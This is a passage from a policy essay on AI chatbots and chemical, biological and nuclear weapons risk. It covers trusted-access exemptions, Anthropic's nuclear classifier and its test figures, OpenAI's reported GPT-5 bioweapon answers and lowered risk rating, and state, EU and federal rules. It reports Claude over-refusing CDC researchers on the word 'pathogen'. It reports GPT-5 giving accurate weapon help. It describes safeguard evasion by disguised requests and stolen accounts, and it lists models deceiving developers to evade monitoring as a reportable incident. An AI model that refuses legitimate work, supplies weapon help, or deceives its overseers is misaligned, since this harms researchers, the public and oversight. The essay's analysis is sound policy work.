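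Small laboratories may have the right credentials for an exemption but nobody to handle the paperwork. In early 2026, one large life-sciences company had far more exemptions from Anthropic's classifiers available to it than all other private customers combined. That may partly reflect demand, but a two-person laboratory working on a neglected disease could still have more trouble getting access, and less money for alternatives, than a drug company working on a profitable one.

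Researchers in excluded countries can't gain access by documenting their work better. Weber told Volz that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons, and that their researchers should therefore not have access to such capable models. Excluding people who work in weapons institutes clearly makes sense, but the rule also excludes the civilian scientists who seem to account for most of the projects in Anthropic's 30-day review. Some of them will go without, some will use other models, and some will evade the restrictions, which makes them look guilty.

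Nationality can be an even blunter test. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that in June the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone to make sure it complied. Had it been able to tell foreign users from Americans, the order would have cut off a foreign virologist at an American hospital but not an American with bad intentions. Anthropic later brought Fable 5 back, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* describes an improved classifier for a reported weakness in the model's cybersecurity safeguards.

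Even a sound decision to trust someone stops protecting against misuse if another person gets into their account. Elsewhere in its misuse report, Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A thief with a trusted biologist's account would have looser safeguards from the first day, and dangerous questions would look like the biologist's normal work. If a weapons project takes weeks or months of steady help, as Anthropic assumes, three weeks of access could cover a fair part of it.

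A company could limit the damage by requiring a physical security key, watching for sudden changes in how someone uses the model, and exempting people only for their own speciality. A specialist in snake venom, for example, rarely needs detailed help with influenza. The company would also have to keep records of the conversations. The covert platform in Anthropic's first case used Claude through a service that retained no data, which hid what the platform's users were asking. Drug companies have good reasons to want the same privacy for unpublished research, but they would probably have to give up some of that privacy to get fuller answers.

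## Why the danger is described as a national-security risk, and the objections

AI companies and many governments describe dangerous answers from chatbots as a risk to national security, and not only as a matter of product safety or ordinary crime. This is partly why AI companies vet customers by employer and country, which is normally a job for arms-export officials. The description rests on three claims: an attack could do as much harm as a war, the possible attackers range from one person to a government, and some of the knowledge needed to judge the risk is secret. Each claim supports different safeguards, and a person can accept one and doubt the others.

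### Harm on the scale of a war

In August 2026, RAND published a strategy against biological attacks that AI might help someone carry out. It covers only events roughly ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic or worse, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic led to nearly 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. If "scale" means deaths, RAND is planning for events that would kill about 150 million people or more, around twice the toll of the Second World War.

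People who think a chatbot could contribute to a pandemic want safeguards in place before release, even if the evidence of danger is incomplete, and they will accept many false alarms. A toaster manufacturer can recall a faulty model after it causes fires, but waiting for a pandemic before acting would be unacceptable. Anthropic and OpenAI reasoned this way in 2025 when they applied stronger safeguards to models they had not shown to be dangerous.

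But the argument from scale applies to fewer weapons than the label CBRN covers. A contagious agent or a nuclear weapon could kill as many people as a war, while a toxin, a radiological device or most chemical attacks would kill far fewer. The ricin attack that police in Gujarat accused a physician of plotting would fall far below RAND's threshold. Governments could handle such plots as they handle other terrorism, without the special precautions that a possible pandemic would justify.

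### Attackers to block and attackers to deter

Governments have run the largest biological weapons programmes, but CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, judged them unlikely to launch a large-scale biological attack in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, adds that these weapons inspire disgust and that a disease can spread back and harm the country that released it. Terrorists and cults may not care about these drawbacks, and CNAS calls their record of attempts "unnerving".

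RAND bases its strategy on this difference. Its analysts sorted possible attackers into six profiles, from a poorly resourced individual or small group to a state whose AI and biology capabilities are close to America's. According to ScholarPeer's summary, they found that the attackers who are easiest to block tend to be the hardest to deter, and vice versa.

A lone attacker with little training may depend on a chatbot's explanations and on mail-order DNA, so cutting off either could end the attempt. Threatening retaliation may do nothing to deter this person, especially if they expect to die or never to be identified. A state has its own virologists and laboratories, and can run an open-weight model or build one, so a refusal from Claude or ChatGPT would hinder it little. But the threat of retaliation may deter a state, because it has cities, leaders and an economy to lose.

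*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes the nine measures in RAND's strategy, which fall into four groups. One group would manage access to information by placing more controls on AI models and on specialised biological tools and datasets. Steph Guerra, the strategy's lead author, told Owens that drug companies already restrict much of what they own, and that she is more concerned about open tools and data, including those from universities. She proposes tiers of access, so that only legitimate scientists can reach the data most easily misused. Owens points out that this could slow science, since biologists have long relied on sharing data freely.

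Another group would restrict access to materials such as custom DNA, although AI design tools can weaken this barrier too by disguising dangerous sequences.

The detection measures are meant to reveal an attempt already under way. An AI company might see a puzzling series of questions, a DNA supplier an unusual order, and a government agency a suspicious purchase of equipment. None would have reason to act on its own evidence, but together they might recognise a pattern. To combine these signs, companies would have to pass information about customers, most of them innocent, to each other or to the state.

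The last group is meant to deter attacks, and RAND includes public-health preparedness in it. An attacker gains less from starting an outbreak if the target can spot it quickly, treat the sick and keep the economy running. Harvard's *Deterrence by Resilience*, a national-security strategy for biotechnology by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), takes its title from the same idea. Preparedness probably won't discourage someone who only wants to kill strangers, but it would save lives after any outbreak, including a natural one.

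These four groups are a better example of layered defence than several filters checking the same text, because a disguise that gets past a chatbot doesn't help anyone hide a DNA order. But several measures become weaker if the United States acts alone. The hardest would also take more than four years to build, while SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues for building the defences before AI-enabled bioweapons become "undeniably advanced", but on RAND's timetable some of the defences may not be ready by then.

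The distinction between lone attackers and states is also not always clear. A state could secretly help a terrorist group, or release an agent and hope the outbreak is mistaken for a natural one. Either could undermine deterrence, which works only if the victim can identify whom to punish.

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. The scenario began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, which caused a pandemic while states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. Participants disagreed about where to concentrate their efforts, and their recommendations depended on a few judgements, including whether to restrict AI models or focus on particular attackers. Their top priority was better disease surveillance and early warning, which don't require knowing the attacker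 in advance.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The claim about secret knowledge has the longest history. In 1979, the freelance journalist Howard Morland wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a small left-wing American magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no security clearance and had pieced it together from public material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The US government went to court to stop publication. Under the Atomic Energy Act, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out.

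Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction that March. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He ruled for the government because he thought that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war, which would be far worse than the damage to press freedom from wrongly blocking it.

The ban lasted about six months. In September, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine printed the article in its November issue. No appeals court ruled on the injunction, so the case set little legal precedent. It showed how hard it is to keep a secret that outsiders can reconstruct from public sources. During the case, a researcher found a sensitive weapons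 report on the open shelves of a public library at Los Alamos, the government's weapons laboratory.

### The bird flu papers

Biologists had a similar dispute in 2011 and 2012, though no law made the knowledge secret. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. They wanted to learn whether the natural virus could evolve to cause a human pandemic. They sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

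In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. Scientists with a good reason to know could receive those details separately. In January, flu researchers paused this type of experiment, initially for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

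The board changed its mind in March 2012, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revised papers made the danger look smaller than the board had feared, public-health officials could use the findings to look for worrying changes in wild viruses, and nobody had found a workable way to give the details only to approved scientists. The papers appeared that spring and summer. Also in March, the US government told its agencies to review such research when they fund it, which moved some of the control from publication to the start of the experiment.

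### Questions and answers instead of papers

A government or journal deciding whether a paper should be published has one fixed text, and experts can debate each paragraph before anyone else sees it. A chatbot writes a new answer to every question, so nobody can read all its answers in advance. Its developer has to test a sample and rely on automatic filters for the rest.

Leaving out a detail is also less effective with a chatbot. A reader of a censored paper has to fill the gap alone, but a chatbot's user can ask about it, and the model may be able to infer the answer from other things it has learned. Judge Warren took some comfort in the fact that Morland's article was not a practical guide. A chatbot can turn the same kind of general account into guidance for a particular reader, although the laboratory trials suggest that guidance alone may not get a beginner very far.

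In other ways, a chatbot is easier to control. A developer that discovers a mistake can change a closed model's safeguards overnight, whereas nobody can take back a published paper. The developer can also give different answers to different people. Trusted access is close to the arrangement the bird flu board wanted and couldn't find, with a company deciding who gets access. None of these advantages applies to an open-weight model, which its developer can't withdraw after release, just as *The Progressive* couldn't withdraw its November issue.

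### From an executive order to an army strategy

When President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, officials had already seen Rocco Casagrande's test tubes, which Time describes as a powerful message to them. The order covered much besides weapons, including discrimination, privacy and jobs, but its definition of the most worrying models began with those that could make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, obtain or use CBRN weapons.

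The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers to report on very large models and share the results of safety tests. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³, a thousand times fewer, if they were trained mainly on biological sequences. A year later, a national-security memorandum directed the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons, to develop tests of AI models' nuclear and radiological risks.

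When President Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order, but the concern about weapons remained. That February, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the United States also dropped "safety" from its institute's name, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center continued to test models for biological, chemical and cyber risks.

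The following month, the White House published its AI Action Plan. It mainly aimed to speed up AI development, but it also called for the renamed centre to evaluate leading models for national-security risks and for better screening of DNA orders. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* approves of the plan for treating biosecurity as an essential part of national-security strategy. Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review also made chemical and biological defence a priority.

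Security specialists have since become more prominent in the debate. In April 2026, more than 100 experts met at Asilomar in California to discuss AI's effects on nuclear and biological weapons (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*). Biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on rules for the new science of combining DNA from different organisms, and the organisers deliberately left biological warfare off the agenda.

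Tucker (2026) reports in *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to ‘fight through’ it* that by September 2026 the US Army had a strategy to be ready by 2035 to "deploy, fight, and win decisively in a bio-contested environment". The Army is therefore planning for the possibility that prevention may fail, while the November policy on DNA screening and several bills before Congress aim to prevent an attack.

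Concern about chatbots and weapons has outlasted a change of president that ended most of the 2023 order, so it has more political support than almost any other worry about AI. The official agenda has also narrowed, since the British institute and its American counterpart both dropped the word "safety" from their names and, with it, some of the broader meaning.

### A nuclear filter that only the state could check

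Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a risk that a company can't assess alone. Anthropic can hire virologists to judge an answer about viruses, but anyone who knows which details of bomb design are correct and secret is legally barred from telling the company.

The NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that government experts looked for ways people could misuse the model, such as for weapons development, and later did the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They worked in a top-secret computing environment, and Anthropic believed no leading model had been used in one before.

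After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that help distinguish work on nuclear weapons from harmless talk about energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that let it share the contents with the company. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, which it announced in August 2025.

Testing the classifier was also difficult because the NNSA couldn't show Anthropic its secrets and Anthropic didn't want to show the government its users' conversations. So Anthropic generated hundreds of test prompts, some harmful and some innocent, from examples the NNSA supplied, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked the scores against the correct labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

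The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. These percentages reveal something about the test itself. Since there were no false alarms, every error was a missed weapons query. The misses were 5.2% of the weapons queries but 3.8% of all the prompts, so weapons queries must have made up

3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.73, or 73%

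of the test. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. If there were exactly 300, about 219 concerned weapons, and the classifier missed 11 of those. Only about 81 were harmless.

A perfect score on 81 harmless prompts is encouraging but doesn't rule out many mistakes. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless conversations about nuclear subjects, or 3,600 in every 100,000, would still have about a one-in-20 chance of getting all 81 right.

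The classifier produced false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a portion of Claude's real traffic. News from the Middle East had led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. Anthropic found that a second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations together, correctly recognised them as discussions of current events. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. That is a fair test of whether it works outside the laboratory, though testers who use deliberately alarming prompts are probably easier to catch than a careful spy.

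Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) overstated what the tool can do by describing it as able to tell a scientist asking about reactors from a spy after weapons secrets. The tool could not tell them apart if the spy asked only about reactors.

The method may also be hard to copy in biology. American law has restricted nuclear weapons information since the 1940s, and officials with clearances know what the restrictions cover. Biology has no comparable category of restricted information, so a government agency would find it much harder to write a list of biological indicators.

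### Secrecy and outside checking

Outsiders can check the arithmetic in Anthropic's nuclear results, but they can't see the indicators or judge whether the test prompts were difficult. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, raised a more basic doubt in *Wired* in October 2025. Khlaaf, who has worked in nuclear safety, pointed out that a model learns only from its training data. If Claude never saw sensitive nuclear material, the NNSA's tests might find nothing dangerous because there was nothing to find, and that result would be little evidence that the tests were thorough. She also questioned whether lightly regulated companies should receive sensitive national-security information.

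Her first point is hard to answer from public evidence, because Anthropic hasn't published what the NNSA got out of Claude, and presumably can't. But a filter may still be worth having before a model needs it, particularly since *The Progressive*'s case showed that a person without secret documents can work out a good deal, and a model might do the same.

Secrecy also lets officials and companies exaggerate or play down a risk without anyone finding out. The best reply is that some secrecy is unavoidable, but people can still check more than they do now. Scientists with clearances but no ties to the company could review the tests. Agencies could publish the number of prompts, how they chose them and the rate of each type of error without revealing the content. The NNSA also has no chatbot to sell, so it is a better judge than a company testing its own product.

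### Suspicion of foreign scientists

A company that adopts a security agency's habit of looking for adversaries may start to see them in ordinary foreign laboratories. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, summarises Anthropic's five biology cases as users who "hid their countries" while seeking help to enhance pathogens or toxins. That sentence is accurate, but it leaves out that the work could have been civilian and that Gregory Koblentz considers military funding for disease research quite normal.

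The United States has recent experience of this problem. In 2018 the Justice Department started its China Initiative to fight economic espionage. It prosecuted some academics, but several of the cases collapsed. The department ended the programme in 2022 after critics complained that it had made scientists of Chinese origin feel like suspects.

People who favour strict controls reply that secret weapons programmes hide in civilian science. Biopreparat did so for years, and according to the CNAS analysis, the State Department is concerned about the possible biological weapons capabilities of North Korea, Iran, Russia and China. A company can reasonably consider an institute's location and sponsors, but a ban on everyone with a foreign passport takes no account of the institute.

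Such bans can also distract from dangers at home. CNAS argued that policymakers had long underestimated the risks from the routine work of well-meaning scientists, as high-risk laboratories and dangerous incidents became more common.

### Commoner harms

GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* focuses on accidents and observes that assessments of AI and biology have mostly dealt with deliberate misuse. Laboratory accidents happen much more often, though they usually do less damage. GovAI expects AI to bring more people into advanced biology, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories with little experience of safe practice. A filter designed to find terrorists might not help a careless hobbyist with good intentions, who could benefit more from a chatbot that explained the safety rules.

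Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, object to the way nightmare scenarios shape policy on unconventional weapons in general, and call current discussion of these weapons "fantastical". Their main argument is that an event can be possible without being likely enough to plan around. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that Amodei's warnings rest on limited evidence, since nobody has carried out an attack of the kind he fears.

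Advocates sometimes make the evidence sound stronger than it is. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote much better plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a leading AI model. But those trials tested written plans, and the one large laboratory trial found no clear gain from using AI.

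Still, planning only for what has already happened would be a mistake, since nobody had flown airliners into skyscrapers before September 2001. The better objection is that an institute has limited time and money, and a year its staff spend on pandemic weapons is a year they can't spend on chatbots that encourage self-harm or help fraudsters. Britain told its institute fairly plainly which subjects to leave alone.

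How much the rare danger distracts from the common ones depends on the safeguard. A classifier for weapons questions does nothing about fraud. Disease surveillance helps against attacks, accidents and natural outbreaks, which may be one reason Shenk's participants ranked it first. Stronger laboratory safety could also make theft harder. Governments that put most of their effort into measures like these would lose much less if the warnings about attacks turned out to be exaggerated.

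### Companies, armies and safety standards

Khlaaf's broader criticism concerns the military's own use of AI. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), she, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that the debate about hypothetical CBRN weapons had drawn attention away from armed forces' use of commercial models for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets, which already affected lives. The models contain personal information about large numbers of people, they make mistakes, and an enemy can attack them. On this view, blocking every question about anthrax would not prevent a company's system from helping an army bomb the wrong house.

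Engineers who build nuclear plants or aircraft must show that their system stays below a level of risk that society has agreed to accept. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and some AI safety groups have replaced this requirement with vaguer tests of their own, and have used talk of an arms race and speculative catastrophes to justify the change. In their account, the fear that a rival power might get ahead makes delay look dangerous, so armed forces adopt systems that would fail the older standards. They conclude that the pursuit of national security could leave a country less secure.

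AI companies have commercial reasons to take the national-security case seriously. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic has listed the nuclear classifier among its past projects with the Energy Department while describing the wider work it hopes to do for that department. A company is well placed to win business if it can present itself as both the source of a powerful technology and the government's partner in controlling it, and the department that sets the safeguards may also be the customer. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026), in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, treat the military's "rapid integration" of AI and AI-enabled CBRN threats as parts of the same agenda, and expect AI to improve defences as well as weapons.

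The benefit to companies has limits, however, because a company can't control what officials do once it has persuaded them that its product is a security matter. In June 2026, the US government's order about foreign nationals led Anthropic to switch off its two best models for everyone.

Khlaaf's argument also doesn't show that the danger from biological weapons is small. A military targeting system and a chatbot's advice on viruses can both be dangerous, and different rules could deal with each. Her criticism applies most directly to how people judge safety. Nuclear regulators ask an operator to show that the chance of a serious accident is below a stated figure, but Anthropic has given no figure for the risk it says remains.

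## Who decides whether the safeguards are good enough?

In the United States, the company that makes a chatbot still makes most decisions about its safeguards, and it can often keep quiet when they fail. On 25 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal described how OpenAI had used that freedom. After the company upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, hundreds of users around the world asked it about making poisons and biological weapons, and it gave detailed answers, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges, according to Pearl's *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (2026). People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the experts judged some of them "deadly accurate".

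According to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's article, OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk that summer because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, but OpenAI lowered the model's risk rating in the autumn. Executives reportedly also told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often. The company suspended the users' accounts and didn't tell the authorities.

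OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries were about poisons. According to Pearl, OpenAI also said that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, evaluates their safety before release, and passes queries to law enforcement when it considers them a credible, real-world danger.

The point about poisons is fair, because a poisoner usually threatens far fewer people than someone who starts an epidemic. Accurate text is also weaker evidence of danger than a beginner's success in a laboratory, and none of these summaries gives the share of answers that the experts found accurate. The lowered rating is harder to assess. OpenAI may have had new evidence that GPT-5 was less capable than it had feared, or it may have found the higher rating inconvenient. The reason matters because a company's own capability thresholds determine when it applies stronger safeguards, but the Journal's readers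 had no way to check OpenAI's reason.

### Leaving it to the company

The most obvious argument for letting developers decide is that they can act quickly. Google tightened Gemini's biology safeguards within weeks, while the new federal policy on DNA screening will take most of a year to come fully into effect. A law that listed the biology questions a chatbot must refuse would probably be out of date by the time anyone enforced it.

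Developers also know more than a regulator. They can test a model with its classifiers switched off, see which disguised requests it answers and measure how many ordinary users a new filter annoys. Legislators have to choose a criterion they can write into a statute, and it may become outdated. California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on "frontier models", which they define by the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer operations than that. If the states count operations as Kaplan does, much of what they require doesn't apply to those models.

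California's lawmakers foresaw the problem. The state's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a state department to recommend any changes to the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The changes would take effect only if the legislature acted on the advice.

Companies can also leave room for research that a badly designed law might prevent. If a regulator could fine a company for a dangerous answer but never for a useless refusal, the company's lawyers would tell it to refuse nearly everything. But companies can also refuse too much when no law requires it, as Anthropic did. During an outbreak, Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because it was refusing questions that contained the word "pathogen", Digi.no reports.

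### Why outsiders want a say

A company that sets its own safeguards pays for all of their cost but would bear only part of the damage if they failed. Suppose a safeguard costs $300 million a year in computing and lost sales, and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 trillion pandemic by one in 10,000. The public gains

$10 trillion × 0.0001 = $1 billion a year,

so the safeguard is well worth having. But a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than $1 trillion, even if a court makes it pay everything it has. By the same sum, the safeguard saves its shareholders only $100 million a year, a third of what it costs them. The figures are invented, but the gap exists whenever a disaster would cost more than the company is worth. Managers may well care about more than shareholders' losses, and a scandal would hurt sales long before any pandemic. Still, the public is relying on their conscience to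 make up the difference.

Competition adds to the problem because a company with strict safeguards may lose customers to a more permissive one, and the BioTIER tests found many permissive companies. A common minimum standard would reduce this disadvantage, and would also benefit companies that already meet it.

Anthropic is one of them, and its June policy framework states, "Self-assessment is not enough" (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic wants large developers to hire independent evaluators, give them access to their most capable models and unredacted risk reports, and let them publish any disagreement about the level of risk. A government agency could rate evaluators and assign them at random to stop companies from choosing lenient ones. Anthropic also thinks there should ultimately be a way to block dangerous models, and lists safeguards against abuse of that power, such as making the agency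 go to court first.

The framework gives priority to biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, but leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most of the ChatGPT queries in the Journal's account concerned poisons, so many of them might have fallen outside the framework's main provisions.

Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argued for a legal duty in September, after Anthropic published its five cases of possible misuse. Gounder quotes him crediting the company but adding, "The bad news is that those efforts were voluntary." He thought it worse that no US government policy required anyone to assess frontier models or biological AI models for such dangers. This is true of federal policy. President Trump signed an executive order in June setting up a government review of new frontier models, but Latham & Watkins'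 *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the review as voluntary.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The three state laws go further than federal policy, and they use almost the same definitions. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The contribution must take one of three forms, including expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

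Each law then makes an exception for information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. This writes the sceptics' library argument into law. The exception makes sense for a chatbot that recites an encyclopaedia entry, but it is much harder to apply to one that gathers facts from ten papers, puts them in order and explains them to a beginner, which is the kind of help that worries people most. If a company argued that every fact was public and a prosecutor replied that the explanation wasn't, the wording wouldn't settle who was right.

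Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state, and the laws recognise four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

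California allows 15 days to report an incident. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois also allows 72 hours. All three states shorten the limit to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, and the fourth concerns a model that deceives its own developer. A chatbot explaining a weapon to a user is therefore not a reportable incident if nobody gets hurt, whatever the user intends. In one example that Digi.no takes from the Journal, a user got detailed instructions for a poison and then said they wanted to kill their parents. Killing both would still have fallen far short of the 50 deaths in the definition.

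### Applying the rules to OpenAI

None of the state laws was in force in 2025. The table shows what they and the European rules would have required if they had fully applied to GPT-5 that summer.

| Rules | Status on 5 December 2026 | Main duties in a case like OpenAI's | Would the answers have been a reportable incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; summarise risk assessments at release | No, without mass harm |
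| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same, under a state office that can write further rules | No, without mass harm |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in stages in 2027 and 2028 | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit | No, without mass harm |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Enforceable since August 2026 | Assess CBRN risk and reduce it to an acceptable level | No, without serious harm |

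The state laws would have been more relevant to the lowered rating. A large developer must follow its published framework, including its method for deciding whether a model is dangerous. If OpenAI had lowered GPT-5's rating without the evidence its framework called for, it could have broken the law. It would also have had to avoid materially false or misleading statements about the risk, although California excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. But if the framework gave OpenAI wide discretion, the company could have lowered the rating and still complied. Companies must publish and justify important changes to the framework within 30 days, but the laws don't clearly require this for a new rating of a model already on sale.

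Illinois is the first state to require large AI developers to pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 2028, auditors will be able to see unredacted documents, and they must describe any material deviation from the law and the reasons for it. Such an auditor might well have asked why a developer's documents described a model as less dangerous than before when employees were still worried about it.

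However, the auditor checks compliance with the developer's framework, so it could find that the developer had kept its promises without judging whether they were good enough. Latham & Watkins also expect few firms to qualify as auditors at first, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety and AI safety researchers may have no experience of auditing.

European law gives officials more power over the safeguards themselves. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the EU's code of practice requires developers to always assess four risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. If a developer finds a risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment until the risk is acceptable. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but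 Meta did not, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

The developer still makes the first judgement about what is acceptable, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and order a company to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could owe €600 million. The highest fine under any of the state laws is $3 million, for a repeat violation.

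GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a few days after the European duties began but a year before the European Commission could enforce them. The Commission says its AI Office spent that year receiving information from developers and talking with them about compliance. Its officials may therefore have known more about GPT-5's risk assessment than American officials did, but the public can't tell whether anyone at the Commission saw the lowered rating or objected to it.

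### The accord and the bills

The newest federal commitments are also voluntary. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before the standards are ready.

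The accord brings in Meta, which refused to sign the European code, and SpaceX, which owns the maker of Grok. An outside auditor would improve on OpenAI's 2025 arrangements. But a company that breaks a voluntary promise risks little beyond embarrassment and the president's displeasure, unless a law or contract also binds it.

Members of Congress have several proposals that would go further than the accord by giving the government legal powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

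- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would give the government these powers without setting binding federal safety standards for developers to meet.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to other people. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

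In the OpenAI case, Schiff's bill would have made the most difference, because a regulator would have had to approve GPT-5 before users could use it. But the regulator might not have noticed the problem, because OpenAI had already recognised the model as high-risk and released it with safeguards that it presumably thought were adequate.

Two other bills were before Congress in July. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days, and the most serious cases would go to congressional leaders within 48 hours, CybersecAsia reports. Of all these proposals, it comes closest to addressing what went wrong at OpenAI, because companies would have to report a danger even if no one had been hurt. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut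 down a system capable of causing a catastrophe, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. The June order that led Anthropic to switch off its two best models for everyone shows how disruptive a hurried order of that kind can be.

States currently set most of the binding American rules, but the federal government could challenge or override them. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the California and New York laws could be prime targets of an executive order that tells federal agencies to challenge burdensome state AI rules. OpenAI has endorsed the state laws as the basis of a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Anthropic wants Congress to leave the state laws in place unless it passes something at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals. Transformer reports that none of the three bills it describes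 would override stronger state laws.

### When should a company call the police?

A company with excellent safeguards could still face a hard decision about what to do about someone who tried to get past them, and reporting every suspicious user would not fix poor safeguards. Rules about models and rules about users therefore need separate arguments.

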